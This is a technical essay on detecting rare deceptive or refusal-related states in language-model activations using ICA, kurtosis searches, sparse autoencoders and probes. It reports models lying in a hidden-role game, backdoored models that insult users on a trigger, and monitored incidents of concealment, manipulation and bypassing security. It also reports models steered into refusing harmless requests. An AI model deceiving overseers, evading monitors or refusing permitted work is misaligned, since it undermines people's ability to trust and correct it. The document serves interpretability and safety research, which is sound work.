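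The search is less likely to find the state when more harmless features compete with it. Suppose GPT-2 Small had 767 harmless features, each with an excess kurtosis of 20 (roughly the median in Liu and Han's sample), and the state occupied the last of the 768 perpendicular directions. The search would have to start within about 34 degrees of the state, and a random start in 768 dimensions has practically no chance of landing that close. Collecting more activations would not help, because this calculation already assumes an unlimited sample.

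The search could remove each direction after finding it, but it would then find the state last. With a finite sample, errors in the first 767 directions would probably obscure a state that weak. Someone reading the components in order of score would also have to read 767 before reaching this one, or about 9,200 across the model's 12 layers.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

Some competing features are unrelated to the content of the text. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) described individual entries of activation vectors that are far larger than the others. They count an entry as massive if it is above 100 and about 1,000 times the median entry. In a middle layer of Llama 2 7B, the largest entry is about 2,600 and the median is 0.2. Massive entries appear in only two of that model's 4,096 coordinates, and only at the first token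 of a text and the first full stop or line break.

These entries hardly vary with the text. Setting four of them to zero ruined Llama 2 7B's predictions, but setting them to their average values made almost no difference. The model needs them as constants, and a safety researcher can learn almost nothing from them about what the model is doing.

Massive entries often occur at attention sinks. Attention is how a model brings information from earlier tokens into the current one, and a sink is a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found that over 98 per cent of tokens in the vocabulary produce massive entries when placed first in a text. They also trained models to test whether massive entries and sinks can be separated. An extra normalisation step cut the largest entry from 3,818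 to 520 but left sinks nearly as common.

The size of the entries depends heavily on the model. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that 20 of 24 recent models met the definition. The largest entries ranged from the hundreds in the Qwen 3.5 family to 696,320 in Gemma 3 27B. Gemma 2 2B, one of the models Liu and Han studied, reached 2,992. A method of preparing activations that works on one model may therefore fail on another.

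In unwhitened data, massive entries distort almost every projection. In 1,024-token texts from Llama 2 7B, each with two affected tokens, those two tokens lie more than 100 standard deviations from the rest even along a typical random direction. This gives an excess kurtosis of nearly 500, so a meaningless direction could outscore every component in Liu and Han's sample.

Whitening mostly confines the problem to one direction, because the massive entries keep nearly the same ratio to one another from token to token. It also makes their size irrelevant. By the two-group formula, a very distant group that makes up a fraction ε of the sample has an excess kurtosis of about 1/ε, which is 512 here, whether its entries are in the thousands or the hundreds of thousands.

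Outlier dimensions are coordinates with large values at many tokens, whereas massive entries occur at only a few. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier dimensions in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B, and none coincided with the coordinates of the massive entries. Outlier dimensions matter less for this kind of search because they mainly have a large mean or variance, and centring and whitening remove both.

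Some research on outlier dimensions uses "kurtosis" for a different quantity. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) measures the typical size of each neuron's activity and computes kurtosis across neurons. This kurtosis reaches its maximum, d, when one of the d neurons is far more active than the others. That neuron's values could still have a Gaussian distribution across tokens, and projection pursuit would then find nothing unusual in that neuron's direction.

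### What row normalisation removes

Row normalisation, which divides each activation by its length, stops massive activations from distorting random directions, but the affected tokens still form a tight cluster. A few massive entries account for nearly all of each activation's length, so dividing by length makes these activations almost identical. Sun, Canziani and colleagues showed that a similar normalisation inside language models has this effect. The cluster lies at distance one from the origin, in a space where the entries of an ordinary activation are about 1/√d.

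With d = 2,304, the cluster lies about 48 standard deviations from the rest along its own direction. If one token in 1,024 belongs to it, the excess kurtosis along that direction is about 490. The search would therefore use one of its components for a harmless feature such as "this is the first token". Since these tokens are mostly at known positions, leaving them out of the sample would be simpler, unless the behaviour of concern occurs at those positions.

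Row normalisation also erases any signal carried by length alone, such as a state that makes activations 20 per cent longer without changing their direction. Normalisation would lose little in the running example, because its rare activations are hardly longer than the others. To detect states that change only length, a researcher can save the lengths before dividing and inspect their histogram, which requires no search.

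### More features than dimensions

FastICA keeps its directions perpendicular in whitened data, so it returns at most one component per dimension, or 768 per layer from GPT-2 Small and 2,304 from Gemma 2 2B. Superposition implies that a layer can hold many more features. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders with up to 131,072 features on a layer of only 512 neurons.

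The cap would be a smaller problem if FastICA returned the d most important features and left out the others. Superposition can also blur the features it does return. Consider three independent features in a plane, equally strong and equally rare, with their directions 60 degrees apart. Let each feature have excess kurtosis κ₀ on its own. The variance along a direction at angle θ is the sum of the three squared cosines, which is 3/2 for every θ. The fourth cumulant is κ₀ times the sum of the three fourth powers of the cosines, which is 9/8 for every θ. The excess kurtosis is therefore

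κ = (9/8)κ₀ / (3/2)² = κ₀/2

in every direction. The data are clearly non-Gaussian, but a kurtosis search has no peak to climb and cannot find any of the three features. Sixth moments do vary with direction here, so another contrast function could find them with enough data.

Real features are less symmetrical, but the loss of kurtosis is general. Suppose m independent features make up all the variance in a d-dimensional space. After whitening, the squared lengths of their direction vectors add up to d, so the average squared length is d/m. A feature of average length contributes only (d/m)² of its own excess kurtosis to the score along its direction. With ten times as many features as dimensions, that is one hundredth. (The running example already allows for this, because Δ is measured against all the other variation along the direction, including interference.)

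### Ways round the cap

Overcomplete ICA looks for more than d directions by dropping the requirement that they be perpendicular. Liu and Han propose it as a next step. But simple multiplication no longer recovers the feature values from the activation. With 10,000 features and 2,304 dimensions, infinitely many combinations of feature values produce the same activation, so the method has to pick one, usually the one with the fewest active features.

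Bricken and colleagues note that the exact version of this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. They also worried that a powerful enough method might recover features from the activations that the model cannot access. This was one reason they chose sparse autoencoders, whose simple encoder resembles a layer of the model. The same concern applies to safety research, since a state the model cannot access is unlikely to affect its behaviour.

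A second proposal, from ICA Lens' *Future projects*, is to fit ordinary ICA separately on several collections of text and compare the results. Ten collections would give up to 23,040 directions in Gemma 2 2B, though many would be near-duplicates. This also reduces the competition, because Turkish text, for example, would take up no components in a collection of English-language coding sessions. A direction that appears only in sessions where the model ran into an access restriction is a better candidate than one that appears everywhere.

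Fitting each collection separately makes features harder to match. Each collection has its own covariance, so whitening differs and the same feature can appear along somewhat different directions. Running ten fits also raises the chance that noise will produce a convincing false find. Someone also has to choose the collections, which requires some of the guesswork that an unlabelled search is meant to avoid.

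The third proposal is to combine ICA with sparse autoencoders. One way is to subtract the autoencoder's reconstruction and search the remainder for non-Gaussian directions. This would mostly remove common harmless features. However, the autoencoder might partly reconstruct the rare state from common features, in which case the subtraction would also weaken the rare state. The remainder also contains the autoencoder's own errors, which may not be Gaussian.

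All three proposals are untested on rare safety-relevant states. Ordinary ICA needs much less data and computing power than training autoencoders. According to Liu and Han, Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, used 4 to 16 billion training tokens per autoencoder, and the whole set took about 20 pebibytes of saved activations and over a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. For ICA, Liu and Han used a million activations per layer. Their program has to hold all of these in memory, which becomes a limit for models with around 27 billion parameters.

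### How rare a concept a sparse autoencoder can cover

In 2024 Anthropic measured how a dictionary's coverage of rare concepts depends on its size. It trained three autoencoders on its model Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. It checked whether each dictionary had a feature for particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and counted how often each one's name appeared in a sample of text similar to the autoencoders' training data.

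The chance that a concept had its own feature rose with the concept's frequency along an S-shaped curve. The chance passed 50 per cent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of "alive" features, those that ever activate. The largest dictionary had only about 12 million alive features. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with around a billion. If each feature also needs a fixed number of examples, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of features.

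Some of the extra features in a larger dictionary divide concepts that a smaller one already covers. Of the three dictionaries, the smallest had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven, which were more specific. Yet the largest had features for only about 60 per cent of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all.

Under this rule, an autoencoder would need only about 10,000 alive features to cover the state in the running example, which occurs at one token in 10,000. Many public autoencoders have more than that. Covering help with violent wrongdoing, estimated earlier at one token in 310,000, would take about 310,000 alive features, and covering the rarer case of taking a disallowed action and then hiding it would take more than 5 million. If the same rule held for ICA, which nobody has tested, 2,304 components would cover only concepts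 more common than about one token in 2,300.

These figures are optimistic for safety work. Anthropic tested concepts that a single word can name, and a deceptive state may have no such word. The autoencoder's training text must also contain the behaviour itself, not just web pages that mention deception. However, a dictionary can represent something without having a feature for it. For example, it can represent a particular city by combining "large city that is not a capital" with "in New York state". A rare state might likewise appear as an unusual combination of common features, which someone reading the features one at a time would overlook.

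Specialised autoencoders are meant to capture rare concepts without an enormous dictionary. Ordinary training minimises the average error, which a concept that appears in one example out of ten thousand barely affects. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) instead trains autoencoders on text from one subdomain, using a "tilted" objective that gives extra weight to the examples they reconstruct worst. The paper names detecting deception as a possible use. But a researcher still has to choose a subdomain in which the deception occurs, and the tilted objective will also give extra weight to garbled text and other oddities that are hard to reconstruct.

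### What sparse autoencoders still miss

The gaps also include common concepts. For the "water" component in GPT-2 Small, Liu and Han found that the closest autoencoder feature was inactive on the passage where the component scored highest. The autoencoder may represent the word with several features, but no single feature corresponds to the component.

A feature in a dictionary can also have a misleading label. A public database describes one Gemma feature as "positive affirmations and encouragement". Liu and Han found that it scored 99.5 on a cheerful sentence about a woman's hobbies, 77.0 when they made the subject a man, and 40.75 on a sentence about a man who likes cars and football. They think it tracks narratives about women. Someone searching the labels for a safety-relevant feature could likewise miss it if its label is misleading.

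*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied numerical representations of places on Earth rather than language, and counted how many of 159 map classes at least one feature could detect. The autoencoders covered between 111 and 146 classes, while the original coordinates covered 151 and principal components covered 153. A class counted as detected at an AUC of 0.60, where chance is 0.50. This low threshold probably favours coordinates that take a different value at every place over features that are usually zero. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a larger dictionary always covers more.

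### Regions instead of directions

All these methods look for directions that mean the same thing throughout activation space. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) argue that such directions are often the wrong unit of analysis. They divide the space into up to 32,000 regions, each modelled as a Gaussian with its own centre and ten directions of local variation. They fit this mixture of Gaussians to 100 million unlabelled activations from Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 2 2B.

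Some regions are narrow, such as one centred on the word "National", and others cover a theme such as films. Regions tend to be narrow in Gemma and broad in Llama. In tests of locating concepts within a model, the method beat a strong baseline trained with labels on five of eight tasks. Moving activations towards a region's centre also usually steered the model's output better than using autoencoder features. Shafran and colleagues found that, on average, 75 per cent of the autoencoder features active on a text had no interpretation evident from that text.

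A global histogram can hide a rare state if what counts as an unusual projection depends on the context. A projection of 3 might be extremely rare when the model is giving tax advice but common when it is writing poetry. Among all activations, the few tax-advice cases would be hard to distinguish from the many poetry cases. They would stand out within the tax-advice region, where far fewer harmless features would compete with them.

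Dividing the space into regions leaves less data in each one. With 32,000 regions, 100 million activations come to about 3,100 per region. A state that occurs at one token in ten thousand has 10,000 members in that sample. Spread evenly, that is about one member for every three regions, too few for a local search to find anything. If the members all occurred in similar contexts, they could in principle fill several regions of their own. However, the fit starts from k-means clustering, which places centres where they most reduce the squared distances to the data. Separating out a state shifted by six standard deviations reduces those distances much less than separating one common word from another, so harmless groups are likely to get their own regions first.

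## Whether deception and refusal failures leave a findable direction

In the running example, we assumed that the rare state lies six standard deviations from everything else. Published work on refusal and deception gives some idea of how realistic that distance is.

### Refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average activation on 128 harmless instructions from the average on 128 harmful ones. They did this at many layers and token positions and kept the direction with the strongest effect on refusals. Adding this direction to the activations made models refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

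This experiment shows that the direction affects behaviour, but it doesn't show how projections along it are distributed, which depends on the sample. Half of these instructions were harmful, so a search for maximum kurtosis might miss the refusal direction in this data but find it in ordinary chat, where models refuse few requests.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) comes closer to showing the shape. It studies a different kind of refusal, in which a model declines to answer because it does not know. Of 784 factual questions, Qwen3-1.7B refused 147 and got 402 wrong. Kazei plotted the activations just before each answer on their first two principal components, which require no labels. Halfway through the network, the refusals were mixed in with the other answers, but at the last layer they formed a distinct cluster.

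The cluster might partly reflect the questions rather than the refusals. All 147 refusals were responses to questions about events after the model's training data ended, and nearly all such questions name a year. But activations predicted refusal better than the question's text did, by 7.4 percentage points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B. On Llama 3.2 3B, the advantage was too small to distinguish from noise.

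A kurtosis search would have worked poorly on the same data. Refusals make up 19 per cent of the answers, close to the 21 per cent at which a mixture of two groups has zero excess kurtosis. If the refusals lay six standard deviations from the rest, the excess kurtosis would be 0.40. Leaving out the correct answers would raise the refusals' share to 27 per cent and change the excess kurtosis to −0.69. The model also has 2,048 dimensions, more than the number of questions, so a search could find a projection with almost any histogram.

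Kazei also found an angle of 63 degrees between the difference of averages and the direction of a trained probe. The probe direction separates individual answers better but, unlike the difference of averages, does not lie almost entirely in the plane of the first two principal components. Keeping only the directions of greatest variance before a search could therefore remove part of the best direction for reading refusal.

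### One refusal direction or many

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found cones of directions that control refusal, as well as several directions that work independently of one another. Kazei found three directions, between 50 and 81 degrees apart, that each turned most wrong answers into the opening words of a refusal.

These results do not imply that a search would find many refusal directions. Pushing activations along a direction can change a model's behaviour even if its ordinary activations have a Gaussian histogram along that direction, but projection pursuit depends only on the histogram.

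In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) measured a direction from the activations for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Each direction came from only 32 prompts of each type, so sampling noise probably made some of them look more different than they are. Pushing along any of the 11 directions increased refusals in much the same way, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased its refusal.

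A simple calculation suggests which of these directions a kurtosis search would prefer. Suppose refusals make up a small fraction ε of a whitened sample, divided equally among 11 kinds. Each kind shifts activations by Δ along its own direction, and every pair of directions has a cosine of 0.5. Along the direction of one kind, that kind shifts by Δ and the other ten by Δ/2, so

κ ≈ (ε/11)(1 + 10/16)Δ⁴ ≈ 0.15εΔ⁴.

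Along the average of the 11 directions, every kind of refusal shifts by about 0.74Δ, which gives κ ≈ 0.30εΔ⁴. The search would therefore favour refusal in general over any particular kind, which is unhelpful if the goal is to find a particular kind.

The refusal direction may also differ between languages. According to *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), the Belarusian direction closely matched the English one at layer 30 of the model tested, but the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to it, with a cosine of about −0.01. The Bashkir signal was strongest at around layers 35 to 40, so a search at layer 30 alone might miss it.

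### When a refusal fails to happen

A failed refusal need not have a direction of its own just because refusal has one. Kazei's wrong answers are a useful comparison, because many of them are cases in which the model should have declined. Kazei looked for signs of these answers in a sparse autoencoder and in the tokens they promote, and found no concentrated feature. The explanation offered is that the model is making its usual attempt to answer, but without the fact it needs. (A tight group of confident wrong answers did stand out in the unlabelled plot, so some may leave a trace.)

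Complying with a harmful request may similarly be ordinary helpfulness applied to a request the model should refuse. Along the refusal direction, the activation would then fall among those of ordinary helpful replies, in the middle of the histogram. The activation would be unusual only in combination with a sign that the model had recognised the request as harmful, as in the earlier example of a broken correlation.

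That example assumed that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, which has some support. *Before the Last Token* (2026) describes arguments that safety-related representations can involve several directions or separable concepts. Joad and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhao and others suggesting that models may already encode harmfulness at the last token of the user's request, before the position where Joad and colleagues measured refusal. But the example's excess kurtosis of 8.2 also required harmfulness and refusal to be very tightly correlated in ordinary use, and there seem to be no published measurements of that correlation.

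If the two signals are strongest at different tokens, a search that treats each token separately could miss the mismatch. Joining the two activations into one vector would solve this but double the dimension, so by the earlier estimate of 6d³/κ², FastICA would need eight times as many samples. Each response would also supply only one sample.

### How far deceptive replies lie from honest ones

Deception probes come with detection rates, which allow a rough estimate of Δ. If the projections of honest and deceptive replies follow two Gaussians of equal width, then

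AUC = Φ(Δ/√2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard Gaussian below z. For Δ = 6, as in the running example, the AUC is 0.99999.

Some of the highest detection rates come from models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on models that behave normally until a hidden trigger appears, then write vulnerable code or insult the user. The probes needed no examples of either behaviour, only the difference between activations on generic pairs, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered with yes and with no. They reached an AUC above 0.99 and worked across several base models, triggers and training methods.

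Anthropic says this is because the models represent "with high salience" whether a prompt will trigger the bad behaviour. Training the models to behave this way may have made the behaviour unusually easy to detect. A LessWrong page on *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* mentions a later claim that simple probes do not generalise to deception that nobody intended to create.

A probe for falsification reached an AUC of 0.979 on *AgentDecept*. The probe used activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts of a Gemini agent, so it measures how one model represents falsification by another. Falsification could be more or less distinct in the activations of the model that commits it.

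Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, studied lies told by language models, mainly Llama 3.3 70B. They had the model play 12 deceptive and 13 honest characters, then subtracted the average activations for the honest characters from the average for the deceptive ones. Computing this "persona direction" requires no labelled lies. On a separate set of 1,730 lies and 498 honest answers, it distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.977.

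Al Zami and colleagues also built a harder test from replies with identical wording. In 190 replies, Llama wrote "I do not know the answer." In 78 of these, it had shown elsewhere that it did know, so the denial was a lie. To detect such lies, they wrote 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, placed the same scripted denials after both sets, and took the difference between the two sets' average activations. The resulting "knowledge direction" had an AUC of 0.793 on the 190 replies.

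The table converts these results into distances, and then into the excess kurtosis each state would have at one activation in ten thousand.

| State and direction | AUC | Implied Δ | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden trigger, generic probe | above 0.99 | above 3.3 | above 0.012 |
| Falsification, trained probe | 0.979 | 2.9 | 0.0068 |
| Llama's lies, persona direction | 0.977 | 2.8 | 0.0063 |
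| Identically worded denials, knowledge direction | 0.793 | 1.2 | 0.00018 |
| Running example | 0.99999 | 6 | 0.13 |

The running example now looks very optimistic. In a million activations, a score of 0.0063 is barely above the sampling error, so it would be hard to distinguish from chance even with the right direction already known. Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 dimensions. At Δ = 2.8, the sample would need to contain about a million lies for their direction to score higher than a one-point false find. Taking the difference of averages between labelled groups would require only about 1,000 lies.

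A balanced sample would make the search easier. If half the replies were lies, the excess kurtosis at this distance would be −0.89, so the search would have to minimise kurtosis. Grozavescu and Girolami's fitted formula for false minima implies that this would take about 420,000 replies in 8,192 dimensions, so researchers would still need a way to obtain about 210,000 lies.

The implied distances are approximate. A better direction might separate the groups further, and labelling mistakes lower the AUC. For example, if 5 per cent of the replies labelled as lies were honest, a perfect direction would have an AUC of 0.975. On the other hand, Al Zami and colleagues averaged activations over each reply, which reduces noise, so individual tokens probably overlap more.

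### Overlap at strict cutoffs

Results at low false-alarm rates suggest that many lies get detector scores within the range of honest replies. Al Zami and colleagues set cutoffs that flagged 1 per cent of the honest answers in each dataset. None of the six detectors they compared caught more than 47 per cent of the lies on any of four models. If one reply in ten thousand were a lie, a detector that caught 47 per cent of lies would flag 47 lies and about 10,000 honest replies in a sample of a million.

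*AgentDecept* shows a similar gap between AUC and detection. If both groups had Gaussian projections, an AUC of 0.979 would imply catching about 79 per cent of falsifications at a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, and 71 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent. The probe caught 56.8 and 18.9 per cent at those rates. The comparison is loose because the benchmark counted false alarms by turn and detections by whole trajectory. Even so, the sharp drop suggests that some harmless turns have very high scores.

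A long tail of harmless turns could be enough to give the direction high kurtosis. A search might then find a direction that also detects falsification, but the passages with the most extreme projections would be mostly harmless. Someone reading them would probably give the direction a label unrelated to deception.

The wording of replies can be a stronger signal than their honesty. In the dataset from which Al Zami and colleagues took the identical denials, most lies are denials of knowledge but most honest answers are not. Even random directions separated the lies from the honest answers well, and the best 2.5 per cent of them had an AUC of 0.926 or more. One persona direction was detecting denials, since it flagged 88 per cent of the lies and 95 per cent of the honest denials but none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge.

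On identically worded replies, the three main persona directions had AUCs between 0.712 and 0.721, below the top of the range for random directions (0.733). A kurtosis search faces the same problem, since high-kurtosis components tend to represent things like stock phrases, such as "I do not know".

### Directions that change with the lie

A direction that detects one kind of lie may fail on another. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of true and false statements, covering definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. The probes worked well on one another's data but did little better than chance (AUC of about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user.

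They also failed when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement broke the instruction. A probe trained on this case had an AUC of about 0.28 on the ordinary statements, so it tended to rank them backwards.

A probe trained on all the kinds of lie together performed well on each, so a general direction exists. Ying and colleagues conclude that models contain both general and specialised truth directions. A kurtosis search would not particularly favour the general one. As with refusal, the result would depend on how common each kind of lie is and how far it shifts the activations.

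Their measurements also show why whitening matters when comparing directions. The ordinary cosine between two probes explained 56 per cent of the variation in how well one worked on the other's data. A cosine weighted by the covariance of the activations explained 98 per cent. This weighted cosine equals the ordinary cosine after whitening, so angles measured without whitening, including those between refusal directions, may be misleading.

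Truth directions also depend on the layer and the task. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, these probes classified similar statements almost perfectly but misclassified nearly every negated statement. They were probably detecting whether the sentence was affirmative. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

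Half of the statements Poulis and colleagues tested were true, so a clear truth direction should produce two groups of similar size. When they projected the activations onto the learned direction, they saw two distinct groups for simple facts. The groups overlapped almost completely for statements that required counting the cities in a list of five, and they were also blurred for arithmetic with two or more operations. A kurtosis search could therefore find a truth direction for simple statements but miss it for the more complicated claims for which a lie detector would be most useful.

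The truth direction also depends on the prompt. For simple facts, asking the model whether a statement was correct produced truth directions nearly perpendicular to those from the statement alone. A search of ordinary conversations would mix many such contexts.

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) counted deception directions by repeatedly training a probe and removing its direction from the activations. They found about 20 directions in Qwen 3B and nearly 100 in DeepSeek 7B and Qwen 14B. These counts may overstate the number of separate deception signals. Without whitening, the best probe direction usually differs from the direction in which deception shifts the activations, so removing the probe direction leaves some of the shift, which the next probe can detect.

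### What counts as a lie

A false statement is easier to identify than an intention to deceive. Al Zami and colleagues count a statement as a lie when it contradicts the model's belief, which they define as what the model consistently outputs when it has no pressure to lie. This separates lies from honest mistakes. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that earlier benchmarks often confused lack of knowledge with deception.

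The definition is harder to apply to models trained to lie, because training can change what a model believes as well as what it says. Al Zami and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Cooney and others, which found that such models often do not hold the beliefs they are supposed to be denying. Activation-based detectors did much worse on new models whose beliefs the researchers had verified.

Role-play is another difficulty. A model playing an ignorant character might deny knowing something without any internal conflict between what it believes and what it says. An observer could reasonably call this deception, but the activations might resemble those of a model writing fiction.

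A search without labels does not need a definition of deception until someone has to interpret the unusual group of activations it finds. The search could also find a distinct state that fits none of the usual definitions, such as the model adopting a character who happens to lie.

### Features labelled as deception

Some of the labelled features in sparse autoencoders have labels that mention deception. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether these features respond when a model lies. They adapted a party game in which one player secretly leads a hostile team. Each model received a transcript that put it in that role, and the other players demanded to know which side it was on. All 38 models lied at least once, although some had only two trials.

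In a Gemma model, features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive during most of the lies. Only a feature about secrecy responded reliably. DeLeeuw and colleagues then turned more than 100 deception-related features of Llama 3.3 70B up and down, but the model kept lying.

The labels may be wrong, or the features may represent text about deception, like Liu and Han's component for accusations of bad behaviour. In either case, searching a dictionary's labels for "deception" is a poor way to find a deceptive state.

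DeLeeuw and colleagues got clearer results from features they had not selected by label. They gave a model 149 prompts about insider trading and compared responses that carried out the trade with those that refused. The two groups separated visibly in a plot of the features, but the features that differed most included "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Securities market regulation". These differences could simply reflect that one group of responses contains trades and the other contains refusals.

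Anthropic's monitoring of earlier versions of Claude Mythos Preview had more success. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that features related to concealment and strategic manipulation were active during some of the incidents. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the model's system card, describes an automated system that flagged transcripts with feature activations at the 99th percentile and found cases of manipulation and of bypassing security.

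This monitoring resembles one part of projection pursuit, reading the passages in the tail of a histogram, but it began with features that already had meanings. It shows that the tails of well-chosen directions can contain real incidents, which is encouraging, but it doesn't show that maximising kurtosis would find those directions.

### Contrast-consistent search and its critics

The best-known attempt to find truth without labels is contrast-consistent search, which Burns and others proposed in 2022. It presents each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no". After subtracting the average activation of each version, it trains a probe to give each one a number between 0 and 1. If p₁ is the number for "yes" and p₂ the number for "no", the probe minimises the average of

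(p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + min(p₁, p₂)².

The first term is small when the two numbers sum to one, as the probabilities of opposite answers should. The second term stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. The method isn't given the correct answers, so someone has to decide afterwards which end of the scale means "true". Poulis and colleagues cite it as early evidence that unlabelled methods can separate true statements from false ones.

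Farquhar and others replied in 2023 that properties other than truth also satisfy these conditions. For any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it mentions a city, a probe can set p₁ to 1 when the question has the property and 0 otherwise, and set p₂ to the opposite. Both terms are then zero for every question, even though the probe has learned nothing about the answers. In their experiments, adding irrelevant words to the prompts could lead unlabelled methods to find those words instead of the answers. They concluded that such methods find whatever is most prominent in the activations.

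The criticism applies even more strongly to kurtosis, which depends only on the shape of the histogram. Nothing about that shape is specific to deception, whereas contrast-consistent search at least uses pairs of opposite answers and a condition that truth should satisfy.

A search for maximum kurtosis has a different standard of prominence, though. It would not pick out an irrelevant word that appeared in half the prompts, because the word would produce two balanced groups. The same word in 2 per cent of prompts would be almost ideal for the search, with an excess kurtosis of 7.7 at a separation of six standard deviations. A rare state is prominent when εΔ⁴ is large, and the distances implied by deception probes make it small.

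Matched data could remove some of the competing features. For example, a researcher could collect activations only from replies with the same wording, as Al Zami and colleagues did, or search the differences between activations on paired prompts, where any feature identical within a pair would cancel out. But the researcher has to choose the pairs, and a poor choice could cancel the state of interest or introduce a new difference for the search to find.

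### No direct test so far

No published experiment seems to apply ICA, kurtosis or negentropy to activations related to deception or refusal, and no one seems to have reported the excess kurtosis of a known refusal or deception direction. Liu and Han's fits to ordinary text come closest.

Researchers could run a first test without a search by taking a chat model with a known refusal direction, projecting a million activations from ordinary conversations onto that direction, and calculating the excess kurtosis. In a model with 768 dimensions, by the earlier estimate, FastICA could reach the direction from its closest starting point if the excess kurtosis were above 5. A value of 0.01 would be no higher than the largest value expected by chance among 1,000 unrelated directions.

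Models with hidden triggers would allow a more complete test, because researchers control how often the trigger appears. They could start with the trigger in 2 per cent of prompts, run the search, and lower the rate until the search no longer found the trained-in state. This would measure the effect of rarity in a real model, with all its harmless features present. Success would still be only weak evidence that the search could find natural deception, which appears to be less distinct.

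Reducing the number of dimensions first might make such tests practical. Ying and colleagues estimate that their activations have an effective dimensionality below 100, although Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 dimensions. Searching 100 dimensions instead of 8,192 would cut d³ by a factor of about 550,000. But their data covered a much narrower range than ordinary conversation. The reduction could also remove part of the best direction, as with Kazei's probe.

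### Recognising a direction with a few labelled cases

Finding a direction without labels and recognising what it represents are separate tasks, and the second may need very few labels. Suppose a search of 2,304 dimensions has returned 2,304 components, one of which is the state of interest. A researcher has m confirmed lies and averages their scores on each component. On the right component, the average is about Δ. On the others, if scores are Gaussian, the largest average in either direction is about √(2 log(2d))/√m, or 4.1/√m. The right component therefore stands out when

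m > 2 log(2d)/Δ².

At Δ = 2.8, picking the right direction from the search's short list takes three labelled lies, while estimating it from scratch with a difference of averages would take about 290. The number of labels grows only with the logarithm of the dimension because the search has already narrowed the possibilities. This is the strongest case for an unlabelled search when examples are scarce, but it works only if the search has found the direction, which is doubtful at this distance.

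Three lies would also be too few in practice. Real components have heavy tails, and a researcher using three lies about company accounts would probably select a component that tracks finance rather than lying. The researcher should pair each lie with an honest reply on the same topic and in similar words, and check that the component works on other kinds of lies, since Ying and colleagues found that a direction that works very well for one kind can be useless for another.

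Al Zami and colleagues used another control that would suit this step. They recorded activations from a version of Llama trained to know the user's gender but deny knowing it, then had the original Llama process the same transcripts. The knowledge direction had an AUC of 0.861 in the trained model and 0.629 in the original, so most of the signal came from the trained model's state rather than the text. But the result was fragile. The best 2.5 per cent of random directions reached at least 0.824 in the trained model, and in a similar test on Mistral the knowledge direction did worse than chance.

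Reading the most extreme passages may not be enough to recognise a lie. According to Al Zami and colleagues, a language model reading the transcripts was the strongest detector overall on the Liars' Bench benchmark, but it could not detect false denials of knowledge. A person reading "I do not know the answer" would have the same difficulty, and would have to ask the model the same question again in a setting where it had no reason to lie.
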